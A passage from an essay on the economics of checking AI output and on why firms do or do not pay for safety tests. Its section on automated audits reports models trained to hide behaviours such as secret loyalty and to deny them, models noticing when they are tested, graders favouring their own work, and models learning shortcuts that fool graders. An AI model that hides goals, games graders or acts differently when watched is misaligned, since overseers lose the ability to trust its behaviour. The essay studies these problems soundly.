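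In this example, AI is cheaper for 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%. Catalini and colleagues call the 10-percentage-point difference the measurability gap. The more important figure is the 20% of tasks in the runaway risk zone, where firms have a reason to use AI but can't afford to check its output.

If AI became cheap enough to do every task, the tasks in the bottom row would move up but stay in the same columns. The safe zone would grow from 40% to 50% of tasks, but the risk zone would grow from 20% to 50%, so the share of AI work people can afford to check would fall from two-thirds to half.

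Tasks could also move into the right-hand column if experienced checkers became scarcer. People learn to check work by first doing it, and AI is taking over the routine tasks that juniors learn from. The paper cites research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is only indirect evidence of a future shortage of checkers, and the paper suggests that simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

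The model is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how large each zone is. Its weakest part is probably that it uses delay to measure the cost of checking. A theorem may go unused for decades, but a mathematician can check its proof today. The paper acknowledges such cases of "easy verification", in which people can judge a result without knowing how the system reached it. How much the model explains therefore depends on how much work is this easy to check, and on whether AI can do the rest of the checking.

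### When full review doesn't pay

Consider an AI output that is worth $80, costs $2 to make and would take an expert $100 to review. A firm that reviews every item loses $22 on each, even if all of them are correct. Now suppose that one item in ten is wrong, and that a wrong item is worth nothing and causes damage of *D*. Without any review, the average profit is

0.9 × $80 − $2 − 0.1 × *D* = $70 − 0.1*D*.

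If *D* is below $700, the firm makes money by using the work unchecked. If *D* is higher, it should not use AI for this work at all. Reviewing every item is never the best choice, however much damage the errors do.

Reviewing one item in 20 costs an average of only $5 per item in the batch, but it misses most errors. In a batch of 1,000 items with 100 errors, reviewers would read 50 items and find about five errors, at a cost of $1,000 each, while about 95 errors would reach customers. Sampling is more useful for estimating the error rate. Finding five errors in 50 items suggests a true rate between 3% and 22%, which may be enough to make a manager look for a common cause or stop using the system.

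Auditors already rely on samples because paying people to read everything would cost too much. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes three senior auditors reviewing 500 statements a quarter from a population of about 100,000. This costs $127,500 a year, or about $64 per statement, and leaves 99.5% of the statements unread. The paper estimates that software could read 100,000 statements for $4,000 to $5,000, or about 5 cents each. These costs are modelled, and the comparison is useful only if the software detects the faults that the auditors would find.

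### How accurate are AI graders?

Catalini and colleagues extend their model to include AI checkers, which cost less to use as computing power grows. However, they doubt that anyone should trust the checkers' results.

Testing a chatbot with AI can be far cheaper than testing it with people. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model plays the chatbot's users in 108 scenarios and a grader marks the conversations. A full run costs 17 cents and takes 12 minutes. The paper estimates that two people would need 27 hours each to do the same work, at a total cost of $1,080. It acknowledges that the automated version is less reliable on nuanced judgements and recommends regularly comparing its results with those of human graders.

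Graders tend to be more accurate on average than in individual cases. In *Trace2World* (2026), a grader and human reviewers judged whether simulated apps reproduced what people had done in the real ones. Their average scores differed by only 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, and they ranked the competing methods in the same order. For one method, the grader passed 79.1% of workflows and the reviewers passed 80.7%. They disagreed about 21 of the 200 workflows, but most of the disagreements cancelled out. A developer comparing two products can accept these errors, but someone relying on a single verdict would be misled about one time in ten.

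The choice of test cases can make a grader look better than it is. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) compared an AI auditor with panels of three medical experts on 400 cases handled by groups of AI agents. The researchers deliberately chose 200 cases that the auditor had flagged and 200 that it had not. On average, the auditor caught 96.5% of the faults that the experts identified and correctly passed 80.8% of the sound cases. It was wrong about 48 of the flagged cases and 6 of the others. If it flagged only a tenth of cases in ordinary use and had the same error rate in each group, it would catch about 74% of faults.

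High agreement can also be nearly meaningless when one answer is much more common than the other. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested software that detects whether an agent really verified its own answer. A human reviewer found no real verification in 75 of 81 runs, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. The actual detector scored only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

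Detailed rubrics help graders a lot. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests AI on long financial tasks, the correlation between a grader's scores and those of human experts rose from 0.20 to 0.62 when the grader had a rubric, though it still overrated AI work. Someone with financial expertise has to write the rubric, but the grader can then apply it to many items.

Measuring an AI grader's accuracy also costs less per item when the grader checks more items. If experts paid $150 an hour spend five minutes on each of 500 items to see how often the grader is right, the measurement costs $6,250, or about 6 cents per item when spread over 100,000 items. A firm with only 100 items would do better to have the experts read them all. The measurement goes out of date when the grader or the system it grades changes.

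Even a moderately accurate grader could change the result in the example of the $80 output. Suppose it costs a few cents an item and flags 200 of the 1,000 items, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones. If experts review only the flagged items, the cost is about $20 per item in the batch, and each error found costs $250 instead of $1,000. The average profit becomes roughly $50 − 0.02*D*. This is better than no review if an error does more than $250 of damage, and the firm still makes money if the damage is less than $2,500. Some of the work in the runaway risk zone would therefore become safe to automate, although 20 errors in every batch would still get through.

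### Automated audits of AI behaviour

AI systems can also write and run tests. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that looks for behaviour such as deception. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating the results of any tools. A judge model scores the conversations and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

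For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each tried 181 situations on every model tested, producing 362 conversations per model. Three judges scored each conversation, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. If a person needed ten minutes to read a conversation, reading all 362 would take 60 hours, but reading the 20 that the judges rated worst would take little more than three. The saving depends on the judges choosing the right 20. Because judges are not perfectly calibrated, Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, part of Petri's documentation, recommends using the strongest available judge and comparing models with one another instead of relying on absolute scores.

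*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. The researchers used it to design and generate four benchmarks in a few days. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. That judge had an advantage because the researchers had refined their instructions partly by studying its mistakes. Bloom also distinguished models with a planted quirk from ordinary ones in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, the ordinary model promoted itself as much as the model instructed to do so.

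Audits are much less successful when a model has learned to hide something. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, 30.9% when it also had summaries of Petri conversations, and 58.0% when it had the best tool. Stronger audits might do better, because the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Petri used its standard situations.

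With detection rates like these, a clean audit is only modest evidence of safety. If one model in ten had a hidden behaviour, and an audit caught 58% of those models without raising false alarms, a model that passed would still have a 4.5% chance of having a hidden behaviour.

Some models also recognise that Petri's conversations are tests. Anthropic rewrote the situations and added a filter for unrealistic messages, which together produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked on being tested. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports further gains from having AI repeatedly criticise and rewrite the auditor's messages, which uses more computing for each audit. Audits may therefore become more expensive as the models under test improve.

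AI seems to be having more immediate success at checking the tests themselves. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in 34,285 benchmark tasks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, 42.2% of those in safety benchmarks and 13.2% of those in mathematics benchmarks. At an assumed $1 per check, the audit would have cost about $34,000, compared with about $430,000 for a person paid $50 an hour who spent 15 minutes on each task.

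Under strict matching, the agent found 63% to 83% of the known defects in three sets of tasks. Only 41% to 58% of its reports matched a known defect, though some of the others were real faults that nobody had listed. People still need to confirm its reports, and the true share of faulty tasks could be well below 25.7%. But testers have far less to read when they start with a list of likely faults. OpenAI has also found that flaws in coding tests have recently become easier to detect, because better models can help look for them.

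### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A second AI model works best as a checker if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a system gets 10% of its work wrong and a checker misses a fifth of errors at random. Only 2% of the work would then be wrong and unnoticed, and a second independent checker would reduce this to 0.4%. But if every checker shares half of the system's errors and misses a fifth of the rest, 6% of the work would be wrong and unnoticed with one checker and 5.2% with two. Paying for a third would only reduce this to 5.04%.

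Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to be severe because AI models learn from similar data. They represent it in their model with a large penalty on AI-led checking but don't measure its size. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers some direct evidence. It compared 84 confident errors by a cheap grader with the median verdict of three large language models. At medium and high reasoning effort, the median verdict contained the same error all 84 times. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but a firm that treated agreement between these graders as confirmation would not have caught any of the 84 errors.

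The same paper found that cheap graders can still save money when they pass difficult cases to a better grader. This combination did not reliably correct the errors the graders shared, but on six sets of tasks it cost less than half as much as the best large model, with accuracy between 1.7 points lower and 1.3 points higher.

A checker from another company may help. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of research on how people work with AI, used a Claude model to check work by OpenAI's GPT models. The two agreed on 90% of screening decisions, and the checker found no incorrect figures in data from 30 papers. Even if the checker missed nothing, that result is compatible with errors in nearly 10% of papers overall. Some graders favour their own work. *FrontierFinance* excluded Claude Sonnet 4.6 from part of its analysis because the model showed significant bias when it graded itself.

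When developers use a grader to select work, its approvals become less reliable as correct work becomes rarer. A grader might accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of a model's programs are correct, 69% of the accepted programs will be correct. On a harder task, where only 1% are correct, that figure falls to 17% because the same grader is checking many more wrong programs for every correct one.

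Training a model to pass the grader makes this worse, since the model may learn whatever earns a high score. That includes shortcuts the grader doesn't notice, like those that inflated METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon. A firm can make such shortcuts harder to use by keeping some checks out of training and having people read a sample of the work that passed.

### Proofs that a computer can check

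Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to give a 600-digit number may be practically impossible, while multiplying them takes a computer a fraction of a second. Software can also quickly confirm that a school timetable never gives a teacher two classes at once, even if the timetable took hours to find.

Mathematical proof is the most impressive example. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program can check each step. The program doesn't need to be able to find the proof itself, and the author's style or reputation can't mislead it. Taylor (2026) reports in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science with proofs of this kind, which anyone can download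 and verify in minutes. These proofs are a clear exception to the idea that people must check AI's most advanced work.

Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. This usually takes much less work than reading the proof, because a theorem that takes a page to state may take thousands of pages to prove. Confirming this is harder for software, because even a proof like seL4's can't show that the specification is right. AI may greatly reduce the cost of proving that a program meets its specification, but people would still have to decide what the program should do.

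Taylor, who runs a company that develops verifiable AI, says engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind mathematics. Results in these fields often have to work in the physical world. Software can check the arithmetic in a bridge design within seconds, but it can't confirm that somebody measured the soil correctly.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Code is between these extremes, because computers can run tests on it but people often have to judge whether it belongs in a larger program. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of the projects involved whether they would accept AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and METR adjusted the results using their verdicts on the original human solutions.

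Maintainers' acceptance rates for AI-written code were on average 24 percentage points below its automated test scores, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Many of the rejected changes had basic functional errors, so the maintainers were not just objecting to style. The study covered only three projects and mostly small changes, and coding models have improved since. Still, passing the tests was a poor substitute for review in this study.

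Reviewing AI-written code seems to take somewhat more effort than reviewing human-written code, but the evidence is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that researchers with largely overlapping data have reached opposite conclusions about review effort and the size of AI-written changes, depending on which projects and AI agents they included.

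An extra 11.8% for review matters much less than the fall in the cost of writing the code. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) assumes that an agent reads about 2 million tokens and writes 40,000 to add one feature to a program. These tokens would cost about $33 at Claude Opus 4.1's prices and less than 25 cents at Gemini 2.0 Flash's. If two programmers each earned $80 an hour, and one took an eight-hour day to write the same feature and the other took half an hour to review it, writing would cost $640 and review $40. Reviewing an AI-written feature might cost $45. Review's share of the total would rise from 6% to more than half, but the total would fall from $680 to less than $80.

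That saving assumes that the code needs at most one ordinary review and that reviewers are available. OpenAI's Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests, or proposed changes to programs, on the code-sharing site GitHub within two months of its release. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 100,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 300 people for two months. Many AI-written changes get no review, and AI agents do much of the reviewing that does happen. Some research also describes people approving changes because they look plausible or pass tests.

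AI reviewers have had mixed results. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites studies in which the tools reduced manual effort but sometimes added comments without making reviews quicker. Somebody has to read those comments and decide which are right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research showing that developers at Google used machine-generated edits to deal with 7.5% of reviewers' comments. This saves some time on corrections, but people still decide whether to accept the code.

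### Testing a capability before it becomes cheap

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, points out that models perform better with more computing, so measuring the most a new model can do is expensive. He suggested that thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile, the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, though he was unsure whether this would continue.

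For example, if a new skill costs $1,000 a run, a test with 1,000 runs costs $1 million. A year later, the same test would cost about $1,100 to $111,000. A tester with a small budget has a strong reason to wait, but by then almost anyone can afford to use the skill, including people who want to misuse it. The results are most valuable while the test is still expensive, because governments and companies then have time to prepare.

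Waiting also saves less than one would expect from the fall in AI prices, because people's time doesn't get cheaper and by the following year testers will want to measure a newer skill that costs more to test. They can reduce the cost by testing at several smaller budgets and extending the trend, but they may miss a skill that appears only at the largest budget. Cottier's argument justifies paying for some expensive tests early, particularly of skills that could cause serious harm, but it is a weaker reason to test everything at the highest possible budget.

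### Does AI work cost more to check than to make?

Work that a person must read closely usually costs more to check than to produce with AI. Five minutes of an $80-an-hour employee's time costs $6.67, more than many AI outputs cost to produce, and further falls in the price of AI will raise the ratio of checking cost to production cost. AI can still save a lot of money, as the coding example shows. The ratio doesn't show whether using AI is worthwhile, so a manager should compare the combined cost of production and checking with the cost of having a person do the work.

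Cheaper AI usually makes checking cheaper when a computer can check the work completely, as with a formal proof. It can also do so for large volumes of similar work, if experts measure an AI grader's accuracy once and then review only what it flags. In PaperBench, running the agents cost six times as much as grading their work with AI. Catalini and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic if they expect the cost of verification to depend almost entirely on human time.

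Their model fits best where experts disagree, faults take years to appear, or an AI system may be hiding something. Current AI checkers are least reliable in such cases, so their low price is not a saving. Much professional work probably combines parts that software can check for cents with a few judgements that need an expert. Those judgements may cost more than everything else, and a firm can always save money by leaving them out.

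## Would firms pay for safety checks that no law requires?

A company that can save money by skipping a safety check has to decide what the check is worth to it. Some checks pay for themselves, because customers stop buying a product that keeps failing. Others mainly protect people who have no dealings with the company, so they can lose the company money even when they are worth far more to society than they cost.

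### The company's calculation

Suppose that a test lowers the chance of an accident by Δ*p*, that the accident would do harm *H*, and that the company would bear a share *s* of the harm. The test also brings a commercial benefit *B*, such as extra sales. It costs *C* to run, and the delay to the release costs a further *D*. A company that cares only about profit will run the test if

Δ*p* × *H* × *s* + *B* > *C* + *D*.

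A $10 million test that cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 million to society, ten times its cost. If the company would bear 5% of the harm, the reduced risk is worth only $5 million to it. The company will therefore run the test only if it expects the commercial benefits to exceed the cost of delay by more than $5 million.

A test lowers the risk of the accident only if the company acts on the result instead of releasing the model anyway. If a model has a 0.2% chance of containing the flaw that would cause the accident, and the test has a 50% chance of finding it, then testing the model and fixing what the test finds lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

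The company also has to rely on its own estimate of the risk. If its managers think the accident is ten times less likely than it is, they would value the test at $10 million even if they expected to pay for all the harm, and so would see no gain in running it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that taxing developers for the harm they cause can't produce the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what they believe.

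The cost of delay can easily exceed the value of the protection. In the earlier example of a model that would earn an extra $1 billion in profit over a year, each day's delay costs about $2.7 million, so two days would more than offset the $5 million. Society loses less than the company does, since some customers will buy from a rival instead.

### Harm to outsiders and the limits of liability

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to incur it. If a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a hospital, the patients bear much of the harm, though they never chose the agent or paid for it. Catalini and colleagues expect externalities to grow as AI systems do more work that nobody checks, because the companies using the systems keep the gains while the risk spreads across society.

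Courts can increase the company's share of the harm by making it pay damages, but only if the victim can trace the harm to the company and the company is able to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

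In Shavell's model, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident when the company spends *x* on care. Society does best when the company chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*.

If the company's assets *A* are smaller than *H*, and it weighs risks by their average cost, it will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A* instead. It therefore spends less on care, or nothing if its assets are very small. A company worth $5 billion that could cause $100 billion of harm would bear at most 5% of it, as in the example above.

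The type of liability can determine whether a company runs a test. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than proper care. Suppose the chance of the $100 billion accident is 0.3% without the test and 0.2% with it. Under strict liability, the test would lower the $5 billion company's expected damages from $15 million to $10 million, a saving of $5 million, which doesn't justify spending $10 million on the test. Under a negligence rule, if a court would count the test as part of proper care, running it would remove the whole $15 million, so the company would run it.

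This solution depends on courts knowing which tests a careful AI company would run, and no agreed standard exists. A company that met the standard would also pay nothing for the remaining 0.2% risk, so it would have too little reason to consider whether to release the system at all. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version of the work on AI regulation, found that if the law also requires testing and the tests are cheap, liability comes close to the best outcome even when developers can't pay for all the harm.

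Limited assets probably matter most for small companies that build on other companies' models. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could in principle pay for a $100 billion accident, and its shareholders would have a lot to lose.

### Tests that rivals can use free

A published test is a public good because every developer can use it without leaving less for the others. Suppose a test costs $10 million to create and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million from it, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

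*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) applies this reasoning, which comes from the economics of information security, to AI tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments fund tests of the most capable models the way they fund measurement standards, through institutes independent of the companies whose models are tested. The institutes would also pay the experts who write and grade the tests, because market wages for this work may be lower than its value to society.

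A developer can keep its tests private, so that rivals have to pay for their own. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to verify AI work to become one of a company's most defensible advantages, which would give companies a strong reason to invest in it. But outsiders can't use private tests to compare different companies' models, and several companies may pay to create nearly the same test.

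### Races to release

Competition can lead companies to cut back on safety even when an accident would badly hurt them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing.

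How much a team minds losing depends on its enmity towards the others, *e*. A team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself when *e* = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Consider a team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

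*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 1, so that capability and safety matter equally in the race.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
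| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. In the model, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and it is lowest when the teams know least about how capable each one is. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, so tests that reveal how capable each company's models are could make a race more dangerous.

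Making companies pay for accidents would not remove this problem, because the teams in the model already lose everything in a disaster. They take the risk because being careful makes a rival more likely to win. The pressure on AI companies is probably weaker than in the model, which has only one winner. In practice, several companies sell similar AI systems, and one that releases a month after its rivals can still make money. The pressure is strongest where managers believe that a small lead will become permanent.

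Racing and limited liability may also reinforce each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that the risk of insolvency and the advantage of being first are more likely to move a company's level of care in the same direction than in opposite directions.

### Spending safety gains on performance

Even a company that pays for good tests may not end up with a safer product. Suppose it sells an agent that asks for approval before each purchase, and it accepts a 1% chance a year of a serious accident. Better testing halves that risk. The company could keep the improvement, or it could let the agent spend money without asking, which attracts customers and brings the risk back to 1%.

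Companies face a trade-off between safety and performance. Longer testing is part of this trade-off, because a system that is still in testing isn't serving anyone. A safety breakthrough improves the trade-off for every company, making systems safer at the same level of performance. But in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, the political scientist Robert Trager explains that companies may then trade some of that safety for more performance, and argues that competition encourages them to do so.

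Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) turned the argument into an interactive model, the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares the effect with risk compensation, in which people who wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets may take more risks because they feel protected. This usually cancels only part of the benefit, but competition between AI companies could cancel all of it.

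The exception in the model is a company that already has the highest performance it can reach. It can't trade safety for more performance, so a safety improvement reduces its risk. Small improvements may therefore help most with the least careful companies, which have already pushed performance to the limit. With a more careful company, only a very large improvement is certain to reduce the risk. The total risk rises in a few cases, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind those cases restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely.

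When a company converts safety into performance, its customers still gain, but outsiders lose out because they remain as exposed as before and don't get the better product. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, aims to make safe designs perform better so that safety costs less. Companies would then have more reason to adopt such designs, but competition could still push them to trade some of the safety for performance. Trager proposes verification that lets each company confirm that its rivals are also keeping their safety gains.

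### Customers, reputation and warranties

Safety checks can bring a firm a large commercial benefit, although the benefit is small in all these arguments. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the example of driverless cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. A hospital may also refuse to buy a diagnostic system without evidence that it works. If a $10 million test wins a contract that earns $15 million in profit, the company will run it even if it doesn't consider accidents.

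Sellers in other industries have paid for tests voluntarily for more than a century. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes how an association of American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. The forerunner tested electrical devices for a fee, and makers of good devices could use the results to show that theirs were better than inferior competitors' products.

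A company may also maintain quality to protect its future sales. Klein and Leffler set out the classic model in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). According to Rasmusen's summary in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), sellers keep quality high when they expect future prices to exceed their costs, because cheating customers would put those profits at risk. Suppose existing customers will bring in $250 million of profit over the next five years. If skipping a $10 million test makes the company 10 percentage points more likely to lose them, skipping it costs $25 million on average.

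Reputation gives firms the strongest reason to pay for safety checks when customers can recognise a failure and know whom to blame. Dranove and Jin point out that a driver may not know why the brakes wore out early. A programmer who uses an AI system will notice code that crashes, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that an AI system misjudged them. Harm to outsiders can damage a company's reputation too, if it is dramatic enough to reach the news and somebody traces it to the company's model.

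A warranty can partly replace a test when quality is hard to verify. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a car. A buyer can't easily judge how well the maker built it, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. A seller who knows the car is reliable can cheaply promise to pay for breakdowns, so a buyer would be suspicious of a seller who refused. An AI company could similarly agree to pay when its agent deletes a customer's files. It would then have a financial reason to test for that failure, though not for failures the warranty excludes.

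### When silence counts as bad news

Grossman also gave a more ambitious reason to expect companies to reveal what they know. Suppose four companies' models would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test, and buyers know the scores but not which company has which. If nobody publishes, buyers assume every model scores 60, the average. The company with the 90 therefore gains by publishing. Buyers then assume the rest score 50, so the company with the 70 publishes too, followed by the one with the 50. Only the company with the 30 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score from its silence.

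The argument holds even without competition. In Grossman's example, a single seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples and can't lie about the contents. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. The buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

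Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind this result, and AI companies often violate several of them. If all eight held in AI markets, good developers would test and publish without a law, and buyers would avoid the others.

The argument that sellers will voluntarily prove their products' quality assumes that proof costs nothing. When proof is costly, only sellers of sufficiently good products gain by disclosing. Suppose products are worth anything from nothing to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and proving a product's value costs $10 million. Sellers whose products are worth less than $20 million will stay silent, because proof would leave them with less than the $10 million that buyers will pay for an unproven product. If proof costs $50 million, no seller gains by disclosing. Statistical proof that an AI agent almost never fails at long tasks could cost more than $1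 billion, so buyers can't conclude much from its absence.

The result also requires sellers to know their own quality. An AI company that has never tested for a rare failure has no result to publish, and buyers can't tell whether it skipped the test or is hiding a bad result. Milgrom's model doesn't cover this case, because his buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back. A company might even prefer not to find out. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to gather less information, and they suggest that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects for this reason.

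Buyers also have to be able to interpret the results. Restaurants rarely displayed their hygiene reports until regulators made them, presumably because few diners treated a missing report as a warning. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can absorb only a few facts, the seller will report the most favourable ones. For example, if a company runs 50 tests with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 and publishes only the ten best, the published scores will average about 89, although the overall average is 50. A careful buyer would assume the other 40 results were worse, but only if they knew the company had run 50 tests.

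Sometimes a whole industry has a reason not to disclose risks. Dranove and Jin mention cigarette makers, who avoided disclosing long-term harm even when their own brand was less harmful than others, because doing so would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI company that advertised that its model was less likely to help terrorists might likewise worry buyers more than it reassured them.

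Publishing a warning about a danger can also help a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own system. A warning lets others prepare, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, so a competitor may speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this and stay silent more often.

In one made-up example of Ding's model, a warning is worth $2.3 million to the laboratory and costs anything up to $10 million to prepare. If a rival speeds up in response, an advanced laboratory loses $3 million and a less advanced one loses $1 million. Advanced laboratories make 60% of the dangerous findings, and the rival speeds up only if it sees at least a 40% chance that the warning came from one of them. With these numbers, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, advanced laboratories publish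 8% of their dangerous findings, and the others publish 18%. Unlike the apple seller's silence, a laboratory's silence can suggest that it is advanced as well as that it is hiding something.

Doubling the value of a warning, for instance with a subsidy, would double the number of warnings, but the rival would then speed up after each warning. Ding still finds that voluntary warnings reduce the total risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward for issuing them is a lower risk to itself, because it wouldn't otherwise accept the competitive disadvantage.

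The assumption that matters most for public safety is that buyers will pay for better quality. They will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their own work, but most have little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help someone attack other people. A company that stays silent about that risk may lose no sales, even if buyers correctly infer the risk from its silence.

### Which checks companies are likely to fund

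The table applies these arguments to several kinds of check, assuming that no law requires them and that the company wants to maximise profit.

| What the check looks for | Who would notice a failure | Who bears most of the harm | Likely spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and broken code | Customers, often within days | Customers, then the company through lost sales | High |
| Leaks of customers' data | Customers, if the leak becomes known | Customers and the company | High |
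| Help with cyberattacks | Victims, who may not know that AI played a part | Outsiders | Enough to avoid obvious scandals |
| Users becoming dependent on a chatbot | Perhaps nobody for years | Users and their families | Low, especially if dependence raises sales |
| A very unlikely catastrophe | Everyone, but too late | Outsiders, possibly beyond what the company could pay | Low |

The cost of testing for rare failures widens the difference. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 runs takes ten times as many test runs as showing that it fails at most once in 1,000, and there are only about a tenth as many failures left to prevent. Each dollar therefore prevents about a hundredth as much harm, if every failure is equally bad. A profit-seeking company will stop testing once it has dealt with common failures. Further testing would make sense if a single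 failure could do enormous harm, but the company usually bears the smallest share of the harm in those cases.

Many checks protect both customers and outsiders. An agent that ignores instructions may delete a customer's files or break into someone else's computer, so a company that tests whether its agent follows instructions to satisfy its customers will also make the public safer. This protection is least reliable when the dangerous behaviour is too rare to show up in ordinary use, or when the model conceals it.

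Managers and employees may also care about outsiders' safety for its own sake and be willing to give up profit for it. Their company can then fund checks that are not worth funding under the formula. But this leaves it less money than its rivals to spend on capability, a disadvantage that is likely to be greatest in a close race, when the checks matter most.

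## What have AI companies done without being compelled?

If the theory is right, AI companies will pay for checks that their customers value, spend little on preventing rare harm to outsiders, and give up costly promises when rivals are close behind. They have made enough public promises since 2023 for a rough test of these predictions. The leading companies have kept many of the cheaper promises, such as letting outsiders test models before release, but have weakened the most expensive one, a promise to stop work on a model that became too dangerous.

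### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, partly through outside experts, and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024.

Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues later scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unsigned wiki page that appears to draw on the same study, gives averages of 71% for sharing safety research, 62% for red teaming (in which testers act as attackers) and 48% for watermarking AI-made content.

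A low score can mean a company did little or disclosed little. Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, so their security is probably better than a score of zero suggests. But outsiders get no assurance from a promise they can't check.

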